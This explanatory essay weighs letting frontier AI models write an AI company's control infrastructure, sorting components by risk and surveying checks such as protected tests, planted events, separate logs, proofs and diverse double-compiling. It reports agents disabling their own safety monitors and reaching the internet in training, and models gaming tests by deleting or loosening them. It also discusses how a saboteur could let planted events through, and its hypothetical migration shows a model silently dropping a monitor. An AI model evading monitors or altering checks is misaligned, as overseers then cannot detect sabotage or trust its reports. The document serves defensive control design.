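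One test measured how well Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic published a worrying result in its report, then told METR privately that the experiment had faults and that the model was probably worse at the task than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

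METR's overall agreement should reassure a developer deciding whether to keep using a model like Opus 4.6. It gives less support for calling the model trusted, because METR wasn't persuaded that the model was unable to hide its aims.

Since then, Anthropic's models have become considerably more capable. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) opens by arguing that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but its listed limitations include the chance that they are stronger than the company believes. Anthropic has raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to thezvi, the threat model behind that rating excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, so it doesn't cover blind spots that a well-meaning model introduces into several safeguards at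 once.

METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted parts of it, but made no redactions. METR had far more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning.

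### Human faults, delay and evasion

People make mistakes too, and an employee can be malicious. Supporters of the stricter policy can reply that different people are at least partly independent of one another. If one engineer in 100 would sabotage a safeguard, which is surely too pessimistic, the chance that two engineers picked at random both would is about one in 10,000. If a model has a one-in-100 chance of doing so, the chance that two copies of it both would may still be nearly one in 100, because they have the same training.

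Letting the model write the safeguards doesn't remove the risk from malicious employees. Anthropic says it can't definitively rule out someone changing a model's behaviour by poisoning its training data. An insider who managed this could affect every safeguard the model wrote, including those for teams the insider had never worked on.

The reply is less convincing for accidental bugs. If a frontier model writes cleaner code than the available engineers, excluding it will lead to more of them. Testing should find many, but a developer with few good engineers and a weak trusted model might still end up with worse safeguards.

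A more pressing objection is that an unfinished safeguard gives no protection. As the break-even calculation showed, a long enough delay can outweigh a small chance of sabotage if the agents keep running in the meantime. But the developer at least knows that the safeguard is missing, so it can cut the agents' permissions, take them off the network or run fewer of them until the work is done. It would have no reason to do this if it trusted a broken monitor. This is a good reply if the delay is a few weeks and the developer does cut back, but not if it keeps its agents running as before for six months.

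Staff may also ignore the ban. An engineer who uses Claude all day would have to work without it on what may be the company's most urgent project, and could easily ask it for a function in another window and copy the answer. That could be worse than allowing the model openly, because the engineer would submit the code under their own name and reviewers would have less reason to suspect a deliberate flaw.

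The developer could accept changes to control code only from computers that have no access to frontier models. It could also keep the protected code small enough for people to write in a reasonable time. Both measures seem workable for a monitor of a few thousand lines, but much less so if the ban must also cover the build tools. A company that didn't enforce the ban from the start would find it hard to check later who wrote what, since even Anthropic's records of which code came from Claude have gaps.

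## The case for dividing the work by component

A developer can let frontier models write the parts of its control infrastructure where a flaw would soon show, and have people and trusted models write the parts where a flaw could stay hidden. Someone who takes this view can accept nearly everything that supporters of the stricter policy claim about monitors and still think it applies to only a small share of the code. But the developer has to sort the components correctly, and needs checks on the finished software that work no matter who wrote it.

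### Users and developers of the infrastructure

Buck Shlegeris described an early version of this division in *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?*, a July 2025 post on Redwood Research's blog. He imagined an AI company with 200,000 AI coders and considered how it could avoid a catastrophic security failure if they were all conspiring against it.

The agents might only use the company's computing infrastructure, or they might also develop it. As users, they would submit jobs to a scheduler, the program that decides when and where each job runs, and the infrastructure would stop each job from accessing anything without permission. Machine-learning researchers at Google DeepMind have roughly these rights. As developers, the agents would also rewrite the scheduler, the operating system and the router software. Shlegeris finds this much scarier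 because it gives them many more places to attack from. He doesn't consider agents safe even as users, because they could still start unauthorised copies of a model, or poison the training data they had been asked to produce, without breaking any rule the infrastructure enforces.

Restricting agents to the user side would also keep them away from much of the control infrastructure, but Shlegeris gives four reasons why a company might not manage to restrict them this way.

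One is new hardware. Some recent networking equipment can be programmed by its owner, which requires new code that is often critical to security. A commenter on the post's section *Adopting new hardware will require modifying security-critical code* added that a company in a hurry might buy a mixture of chips, including other AI companies' hardware, and need many infrastructure changes quickly.

A company also has a strong reason to let a model work on infrastructure code if the model can make that code run much faster. Shlegeris guesses that most gains in training efficiency will come from code that isn't critical to security, although some low-level network configuration is critical.

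A company may also rebuild its infrastructure for security. It might fear that adversaries know of flaws in off-the-shelf software, or suddenly decide to reconfigure its data centres, and either could require a lot of new code quickly. Anthropic has already begun doing this, using Claude to help replace outside software.

Shlegeris's remaining reason is efficiency, and it is the most disputed. Companies now use computing power to save their researchers' time, for instance by giving each person a separate environment so that nobody breaks anyone else's work. In his scenario, which uses numbers he calls sloppy, the company has seven times the computing power of mid-2025 but about 10,000 times the coding labour, so each coder has roughly a thousandth as much computing power. The company would then want agents to share machines, which makes it much harder to track what information passes between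 them. This wouldn't require the agents to write any infrastructure, since the company would only stop using protections it already has, though it might then need new ones.

A commenter replied that isolation can itself be efficient because it stops one worker's mistake from spoiling everyone else's work, which matters more as the number of workers grows. Shlegeris answered that agents could get nearly all of that benefit from voluntary habits, such as naming conventions for who may change which file. These habits prevent accidents but don't stop an agent that ignores them. The commenter doubted that agents would be reliable enough, guessing that they would have to follow the conventions about 99.9999% of the time. The commenter's "very weak guess" was that security would improve overall, provided that scheming AIs didn't sabotage the new infrastructure, which leaves open who should write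 it.

Shlegeris was "quite unsure" how strong these pressures would be. He had asked infrastructure engineers at AI companies, but they mostly hadn't thought about that kind of future.

At Anthropic, the line between users and developers has probably blurred already, since Claude writes most of the production code. The line also suits control infrastructure poorly, because a component's level in the software stack is a poor guide to how much harm it could do. A program that ranks alerts may sit well above the operating system and scheduler, yet a flaw in it could hide a great deal. A tool that installs drivers might sit below them and be fairly harmless. A developer therefore needs to assess each component separately.

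### A sorting rule

Two questions do most of the sorting:

1. Can people see a defect from outside the component, without relying on what the component itself reports?
2. Could a defect hide other failures?

A frontier model can write a component under ordinary review if people can see its defects and those defects don't hide other failures. A person or a trusted model should write any component whose defects people can't see and could hide other failures. In mixed cases, the choice depends on whether the developer can add an outside check that makes defects visible. The rule and the table are this reference's own analysis. The log parser in the third row is a program that turns raw records into a form a monitor can read.

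| Component | Can people see a defect from outside? | Could it hide other failures? | Author | Reviewer | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | Yes, by comparing it with the records | Only from people who look nowhere else | Frontier model | Any engineer | Recount a sample of its figures from the raw log |
| Set of test cases | Partly, because a weak test still passes | Yes, if it replaces a stronger test | Frontier model may add cases; only people may change or delete them | Engineer responsible for the component under test | Break the component on purpose and see whether a test fails |
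| Log parser | Yes, if the company keeps the raw log | Yes, because the monitor never sees an entry that the parser drops | Frontier model | Engineer from the monitoring team | Run a second parser, written by a person or trusted model, and compare |
| Alert routing | Only with planted events | Yes | Person or trusted model for the ranking and cut-off; frontier model for the connectors | Engineer from another team | Plant harmless events and time their arrival |
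| Sandbox's network rules | Not until an agent or a tester finds the gap | Yes, once an agent acts where no monitor can see it | Person | Security engineer | Probe from inside, and add a second block by a different author |
| Permission system | No, because legitimate requests still succeed | Yes, because extra rights may extend to logs and monitors | Person or trusted model | Two people | Try forbidden requests, and prove that the code follows the written policy |

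How much care a component needs depends as much on the system around it as on the component itself. If the company deletes its raw logs after parsing them, nobody can check the parser's output against them, so the parser needs the same care as the permission system. A dashboard needs more care if it also has a button that stops agents.

OpenAI made a change like the one in the network row after an agent in training reached the internet in September. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the company added blocks at two independent levels, either of which should prevent the same access.

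A mixed policy can keep most of the time saved by using a frontier model. In the alert-service example, the model cut the job from ten weeks to 4.6, four of them spent waiting. If a person writes the ranking, which takes one of the engineer's six weeks of writing, and the model writes the rest, the job takes 5.5 weeks (1 for the person's writing, 0.5 for the model's and 4 for waiting). The company still gets more than four-fifths of the saving. If the sensitive parts took three of the six weeks, the job would take 7.3 weeks, and the company would get only half the saving. Review would add time in both cases.

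The sorting also needs enforcement. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, warns that coding agents routinely change files outside the task they were given. It recommends requiring particular reviewers for sensitive files and automatically flagging changes outside the requested scope. Without these safeguards, a frontier model asked to tidy the dashboard could edit the permission system in the same pull request.

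### Checks that work whoever wrote the code

A test that the author can't edit probably takes the least effort of these checks. OWASP describes how agents get a failing test to pass without fixing the code. They may delete the test, replace the code under test with a stand-in, rewrite the test to expect the faulty result, or loosen it to accept any non-empty value instead of one particular value. OWASP says that passing tests provide "no independent assurance" if the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests. It advises people to write tests for access rights and other security-critical functions by hand.

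A developer can keep those tests in a separate codebase that the code's author can't edit, and have the merge system fetch them from there. The developer should also keep some of the tests secret, since a model that can read every test can write code that passes them and does little else. Even then, the tests cover only situations that someone thought of.

Tests before a merge also give little assurance that an alert will reach anyone six months later. To check this, the developer can plant harmless events in the live system. For example, a scripted job might request a password it isn't authorized to have. If no alert arrives, something has broken between the monitor and the person on duty.

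The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs a more ambitious version of this, with people playing the attackers. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes the results at two critical infrastructure organisations that had asked for the tests. The testers broke into several workstations at one organisation and moved on to other systems without being flagged by its security centre, while the other organisation's centre caught and isolated the first attempt. The tests showed that an absence of alerts could mean very different things at the two organisations.

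The number of planted events needed depends on how much the defect hides. If a defect drops a fraction *f* of the alerts in some class, the chance that at least one of *n* planted events in that class goes missing is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

With one planted event a day, a defect that drops half the alerts has a 99% chance of showing up within a week. A defect that drops 5% of them has a 30% chance of showing up in the first week and a 95% chance within 60 days. Earlier detection could change the break-even chance a lot. For a defect five times as bad as having no safeguard, the break-even chance rises from 2% to 80% if planted events expose the defect after one week instead of 40.

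However, the formula assumes that the defect treats planted events like real ones. A saboteur would try to let planted events through and drop only real ones, so the program that generates the planted events needs to vary them and be kept where frontier models can't read it. Planted events are nearly useless against a backdoor that stays inactive until it receives a secret signal.

The test should cover the response as well as the alert. In OpenAI's September case, a person began reviewing the alert within minutes, but Mediafax reports that the run stopped only after about two and a half hours. OpenAI also found similar cases that its monitoring had rated as less severe than expected. In some, the agent had failed to get the information it wanted, and the monitoring system treated that failure as a sign that the agent had not reached the outside at all. A developer that only counts alerts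 would miss both problems, so it should also record the severity of each alert and how long someone takes to stop the job.

Records kept on a separate system help with failures that nobody catches at the time. In its August 2026 design for government logging, CISA calls logging a "security-critical capability whose compromise can blind detection". Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) reports that CISA warns against keeping only the version of a record that an analysis system has already processed. This warning applies to log parsers, because a bad parser can do permanent damage if its output is the only copy. CISA also wants organisations to check whether they would notice if their logging got worse, and it treats the output of AI tools as derived data, separate from the authoritative record of events.

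The machine that runs an agent should be able to add entries to the separate log store but not change or delete them, and a different team should hold the keys. Numbering the entries makes gaps visible. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, already has a similar requirement for centralised, tamper-resistant logs.

A separate log store can't preserve an entry that never reaches it. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a security company's co-founder, recommends using the log of the system that receives a request and treating the agent's own account as a claim. If a network gateway recorded 500 connections and the agents' logs contain only 480, someone can look for the other 20.

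### Refusing to run unmonitored work

OpenAI found several cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). A developer can prevent the simplest version of this with a scheduler rule. The scheduler starts a job only after the monitoring service confirms that it is receiving the job's records, and it stops the job if the records stop arriving.

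This changes who notices a missing monitor, because an engineer whose job won't start will complain within minutes.

In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in AI training and evaluation. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they also ask companies to confirm that monitors, logs and shutdown controls work before restarting agents after an incident. The article says they suggest replaying the incident to see whether the stronger controls would have caught it. The agencies recommend giving agents no access to monitoring processes or logs.

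Under this rule, a fault in the monitoring service could stop every job in the company, and staff would soon want exemptions for urgent work. Each exemption is another way to run a job without a monitor, so the list of exemptions needs as much protection as the rule. The rule also doesn't ensure that the monitor is effective, since a monitor that receives every record and rates them all harmless would satisfy it.

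### Proofs and their specifications

All the checks so far can miss a rare case. A machine-checked proof can cover every case, including those nobody thought to test. The developer first writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. The author then supplies the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a small separate program called a proof checker verifies each step of the proof. The developer doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof, since a false one will fail the check.

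For a permission system, the specification might be: for every agent *a* and every tool *t*,

if the system grants *t* to *a*, then the policy allows *a* to use *t*.

A tester could try thousands of combinations of agents and tools and still miss a bad one, while a valid proof would show that there are none.

The proof guarantees only what the specification states. A system that refuses every request would meet the specification above. To rule this out, the developer would have to add the reverse condition, that the system grants every request the policy allows. Neither condition requires the system to record its decisions, so a version that keeps no log would also pass. If the policy gives an agent too many rights, a system proven to meet both conditions will still grant them.

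People would still have to read the specification very carefully, but it may be much shorter than the program. This could eventually make a frontier model an acceptable author for some of the most sensitive components. Permissions and network rules are good candidates because people can state the requirements exactly. A monitor that is itself a model is a poor candidate because nobody has an exact definition of a harmful action to put in the specification.

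Proofs also usually concern the source code or a mathematical description of it, so they provide little assurance if the compiler adds behavior that isn't in the source.

### From source code to the running program

Reproducible builds are one defence. Two parties separately build the same source code and compare the results byte for byte. If someone has tampered with one party's build machine, the results will differ. The build must give the same output for the same input, so the developer has to remove sources of variation such as embedded dates.

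If both parties use the same corrupted compiler, however, their results will match and both will be corrupted. Ken Thompson described such an attack in his lecture. He changed a compiler so that it added a backdoor whenever it compiled the login program. He also made it add both changes whenever it compiled a new copy of itself, so they would survive after he deleted them from the source code. He tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, and nobody there detected it.

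David A. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a paper he first presented in 2005, explained how a second compiler can expose the attack. Call the suspect compiler *A*, its source code *s*, and the second, trusted compiler *T*. The method has three steps:

1. Compile *s* with *A*. The result should be identical to *A*. If it isn't, the compiler can't reproduce itself, and the tester has to find out why before going on.
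2. Compile *s* with *T* to get a new compiler, *B*. Its bytes will normally differ from those of *A*, because two compilers translate the same source code differently, but it should behave as *s* requires.
3. Compile *s* again, this time with *B*, to get *C*. Compare *C* with *A*.

If *C* and *A* are identical, *s* accounts for everything in *A*. The suspect compiler played no part in making *B* or *C*, so it could not have copied any hidden changes into them. If *C* and *A* differ, either something is hidden in *A* or one of the method's assumptions is false.

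Wheeler lists four assumptions. *T* and the machines used for the test must not contain the same hidden changes as *A*. *T* must interpret the language of *s* in the same way as *A*, the tester must keep options and other inputs the same, and the compiler must be consistent from one run to the next. *T* can be very slow, and can even be malicious in other ways, provided this doesn't affect the result.

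An old compiler makes a good *T*, since its makers are unlikely to have prepared an attack on a compiler that didn't exist yet. Similarly, a company worried about its frontier models could use a compiler from before AI models wrote much code. It would have to be sure the copy was authentic, and Wheeler prefers protected original media to a copy from the internet. He also notes that a tester can treat all the software on a machine as *A*. That would help with the stricter policy's problem with build tools, though rebuilding all the software would be a large job.

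The first demonstration used the small compiler tcc as the suspect and GCC, a widely used compiler, as *T*. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)* (2009) lists further demonstrations on a Lisp compiler and on GCC itself. Wheeler also supported the method with formal proofs, which he described in *Success on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) as the strongest form of proof he knew of.

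The method's two main limits are that it applies only to the particular copy tested and shows only that the program matches its source code. If the source code contains a backdoor, the program will too, and the comparison will still succeed. Wheeler also warns that an attacker could put malicious code into one version of the source and remove it from the next. If the company used the malicious version to compile its successor, the attack can persist in a compiler whose current source code is clean. He therefore recommends repeating the check on every release, or at least periodically. A company whose models change its build tools every day would need to automate the check.

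### A migration that drops a monitor

Suppose a company moves its evaluation jobs from an old launcher to a new one and asks a frontier model to do the migration. The old launcher attaches a monitor to each job, and a test requires one. The model copies the structure of another team's launcher, which has no monitor. The test then fails, so the model changes it to require only that the job starts. Every test now passes, and the model describes the pull request as "port launcher, update tests". (Something similar happened at OpenAI, where an agent removed a monitor "in order to match a reference implementation", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).)

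The model may have meant no harm, but the checks give the same results either way.

| Check | Would it catch the missing monitor? |
|---|---|
| The launcher's own tests | No, because the model changed the one that mattered |
| A flag on any change to a test | It would point to the change, but a person would have to see why it matters |
| A flag on a fall in the number of conditions tested | No, because one condition replaced another |
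| A test the model can't edit | Yes, before the merge, if it runs on the new launcher |
| The rule against unmonitored jobs | Yes, when the first job tries to start |
| Planted events | Yes, if some of them run through the new launcher |
| Separate logs | Only if someone compares them with the scheduler's list of jobs |
| A proof | Only if the specification requires a monitor on every job |
| Reproducible builds and double-compiling | No, because the program matches its source code |

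The protected test could easily fail to help. If it still runs on the old launcher, it will keep passing for as long as the company retains that code, even though every real job starts on the new one. Planted events have the same weakness. The rule against unmonitored jobs is more reliable because it is part of the scheduler, which both launchers have to use. This is a reason to put the most important checks at points that every job must pass through, and to leave those points out of the migration.

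That rule also fails if the model keeps the monitor but the new launcher sends it only the first 1,000 characters of each action. The monitor confirms that it is receiving records, so the job starts. A planted event would expose the problem only if the suspicious part came after the first 1,000 characters. Comparing the monitor's input with the separate log would be a better check, because the entries would differ in length.

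### The part that still needs trust

The checks are software too. If a frontier model writes the program that plants events, the original problem now applies to that program. If a person writes it, the company relies on that person's care and on the underlying tools.

The checks can be much smaller than the software they check. Suppose, to use invented numbers, a company has 100,000 lines of control infrastructure. It might need 3,000 lines of protected tests, 1,000 lines to plant events and compare logs, and 500 lines in the scheduler. People could write and thoroughly review those 4,500 lines in a reasonable time. Adding the most sensitive components, such as alert ranking and permission rules, might bring the protected code to 15,000 lines. Frontier models could write the other 85,000 under ordinary review.

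Wheeler's method also requires the tester to trust *T*, the program that compares the results, the machines that run the test and the source of the copies. But *T* only has to compile one program and can be slow, so a company might be able to write its own. Different organisations can also repeat the test with different compilers, and an attacker would then have to corrupt all of them in the same way. The US agencies' practices apply a similar idea to investigations. The National Law Review reports that they recommend having humans verify key facts and cross-checking those facts with models from outside the family that caused the incident.

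Shrinking the trusted part also makes it more important. The company lets frontier models write everything else because it relies on these checks, so a flaw in the scheduler's rule could do more damage than it would have when people wrote all the code. A saboteur would have good reason to target the checks. The company has to keep frontier models from changing them, and preferably from reading the secret ones, which is hard if every engineer uses those models to search the codebase.

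The company will also have to keep updating the checks, because each new launcher, type of log or piece of hardware may require a change to the protected code. The pressures that Shlegeris describes apply to that code too. A company moving thousands of jobs to new machines in a few weeks will be tempted to let the frontier model doing the migration update the checks as well.

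## How much time frontier models save once review is counted

A developer who needs safeguards quickly can't use an alert service that is finished but still waiting for review. Most published figures on AI coding measure stages before delivery, either the code written or the changes merged. The studies that follow the work through to delivery find much smaller gains.

### From code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, combining public activity from 2022 to 2026 with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. A same-year comparison would have been less reliable because many developers who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately.

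The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
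| Releases | 1.3 times |

So coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. As an illustration, give code (*c*) and human effort (*h*) equal weight and start both at 1:

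output = (½ × *c*^−3 + ½ × *h*^−3)^(−1/3)

The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, which equals 1/(1 + 3). If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and an unlimited amount would add almost nothing more.

The design is good at showing that gains shrink from one stage to the next, since it measures every stage for the same people. It is weaker on the size of the gains because developers chose when to adopt the tools, although the study found no sign that adopters' output was already growing faster than other developers'. A count of releases would also miss any growth in what each release contains. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which includes most control infrastructure.

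A second study, by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard, does cover companies' internal work. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that they used records from more than 700 software companies up to March 2026. After the companies introduced coding agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but project-tracking records showed no statistically significant change in the rate at which they completed tasks and larger features. There may have been a gain too small to detect, but it can't have been close to the increases enthusiasts report from their own work.

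Review seems to have absorbed much of the difference. The average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, and the share of requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled. The companies responded by having 14% more of their staff take part in review.

### How one company doubled its output

The best evidence on merged changes comes from a single mid-sized business software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each of them merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026.

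In the tenth month, April 2026, the company's pull requests per active developer reached 44.3, which was 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2 a month. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company over the period. He et al. compared each developer with their own earlier record and with other developers in the same month, and estimated that AI accounted for a 1.46-fold increase. About 12 percentage points of that increase came as soon as a developer adopted the tools, and the rest built up with use. They are fairly confident about the direction of the effect but less so about its size, because the tools were not assigned at random and more productive developers may have used them more.

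Developers reached the target without splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and most of the extra requests added features or fixed bugs. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is much weaker evidence for safeguards, because engineers undo a change only after they notice that it has broken something, and safeguards can fail silently.

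The company's faster output also came with less human review per pull request. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

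A developer that lets an untrusted model write safeguards can't save time this way, because human review is its main reason for accepting the risk. The relevant comparison is the pull requests that people at the company reviewed properly, and those took longer to merge. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

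The company isn't an isolated case. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter, found that human comments per thousand lines of code fell for every type of change, including changes with no trace of AI. People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often, typically by about eight percentage points, but this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

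For control infrastructure, the age of the code could matter as much as the model. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022. In older codebases the increase was 12%, too small to distinguish from chance. A new alert service might therefore benefit much more from AI than a change to a ten-year-old permission system. But the newer codebases also used more modern programming languages and tools, so age may not be the cause.

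### METR's trials and surveys

METR ran the best-known experiment on AI coding in early 2025. It had 16 experienced open-source developers work through tasks from their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that they had expected to be 24% faster with AI and still believed afterwards that they had been 20% faster.

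That result is now mainly of historical interest, since most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. But it is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much time AI saves them.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new developers were an estimated 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

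METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Some also ran several agents at once and did other work while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR's February summary concluded that recent models do speed developers up materially, but there is no longer a good experimental estimate of how much.

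Surveys give higher figures. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April how AI affected their work. The median reported gain in speed was 3 times, but the median reported gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. People use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data, and these tasks count fully towards speed but little towards value. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

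The closest thing to a measurement of time saved in safety engineering also comes from METR's staff. METR (2026) took 5,305 records of seven employees' work with Claude Code in January and had another model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. By those estimates, the employees worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast with Claude Code, depending on the person. METR treats this as a soft upper bound, partly because the model usually gave longer estimates than people did for the same work.

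Even an accurate figure of this kind would be hard to apply to a safeguard. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day coding at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings, and so gets 2.5 times as much done overall. That calculation works for someone who always has more coding to do, but building a safeguard is a single job with a fixed amount of each kind of work. If half of the job goes four times as fast and the other half doesn't speed up, the whole job goes only 1.6 times as fast.

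### Anthropic's research pace

Anthropic's research shows the same gap between individual speed and overall progress. The Indian Express reported that employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR called these answers very weak evidence, because staff answered informal polls with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing.

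Estimates for the company as a whole are far lower, though they have been rising. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks) put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. METR's figure in November was 1.9 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that it was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released.

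METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. On a simple reading, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 and would by itself have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, a little short of doubling it. But METR's wider range for the overall acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times, so AI could well have doubled the pace or fallen far short of that. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research.

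All of these estimates describe how fast models improve on benchmarks. METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Safeguards are hard to check, so they may not arrive 1.9 times as fast.

### A 100-day project

None of these studies timed anyone building a monitor, a sandbox or a permission system, so any estimate of the time saved on control infrastructure is a guess. A hypothetical project can at least show which assumptions affect that estimate most.

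The project takes people 100 days. A frontier model writes the code five times as fast as people but doubles review time, because reviewers have to look for deliberate flaws as well as mistakes. A trusted model, if it is good enough to do the job, writes the code twice as fast as people and increases review time by a third.

| Stage | People | Frontier model | Trusted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 20 days | 20 days | 20 days |
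| Writing | 40 days | 8 days | 20 days |
| Review | 15 days | 30 days | 20 days |
| Testing and rollout | 25 days | 25 days | 25 days |
| Total | 100 days | 83 days | 85 days |

Both models save a good deal of time compared with people, but the frontier model finishes only two days before the trusted one. It saves 12 days in writing but needs ten more days of review. If neither model added review time, the totals would be 68 days for the frontier model and 80 for the trusted one.

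An even faster frontier model would help little. If it wrote the code instantly, the project would still take 75 days, only eight fewer. Cutting review back to 15 days would save nearly twice as much time.

The assumption about review time therefore determines the result, and the studies give only a rough idea of whether doubling that time is reasonable. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests labelled as AI-written were about 56% longer than others. They also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than other requests of the same size. If review time grew in proportion to length, the two effects together would multiply it by 1.87, from 15 days to 28. But longer pull requests may do more, in which case the project would need fewer of them. Much of the extra time may also have been spent waiting for a reviewer to become free.

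These reviewers were looking for ordinary mistakes, and reviewers who suspect sabotage would presumably read more slowly. But code from a weaker model may contain more mistakes and go back to its author more often, so adding only a third to review time could be too generous to the trusted model.

The models can also save time in testing and rollout by writing tests and fixing the faults they uncover. Suppose this work takes 10 of the 25 days, and for the other 15 the new system runs alongside the old one while the team watches it. If each model speeds up those 10 days as much as it speeds up writing the code, the frontier model saves another eight days and the trusted model another five.

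| Assumption | Frontier model | Trusted model |
|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 83 days | 85 days |
| Neither model adds to review | 68 days | 80 days |
| The frontier model triples review | 98 days | 85 days |
| The models also speed up 10 days of testing | 75 days | 80 days |

People in the industry doubt that these later stages have sped up much. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* cites a GitLab survey of 1,528 software and security professionals, 85% of whom said AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it. GitLab's report adds that security scanning and deployment also hold up work. The company sells tools for those stages, so it has an interest in the finding, but the finding fits the Harvard results.

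A developer can shorten some of the waiting without a model's help. For example, planting ten harmless events a day instead of one would cut the wait for a 95% chance of exposing a small fault in alert routing from 60 days to six. But this would help every author equally, and it wouldn't speed up the search for a fault that appears only at the end of the month or under unusually heavy load.

The developer could also put more people on review. If two reviewers split the frontier model's code evenly, the 30 days of review would become 15 and the project would take 68. The engineers who would otherwise have spent 40 days writing the code are free to help review it, which is an advantage of using a fast author. But two people who each read half of a permission system may miss a flaw that depends on both halves. The company may also have only a few people who know the system well enough to review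 it.

A developer could collect real figures without much difficulty by recording when a team agreed on the requirements, how many hours reviewers spent on the code, and when the live system first caught a planted event. Doing this for a dozen components, with each component's author assigned at random, would show more about the time saved on safeguards than any of these studies can. The developer would also need to keep the reviewers' standards the same throughout, because otherwise a fall in review time might only mean that people had stopped reading carefully.

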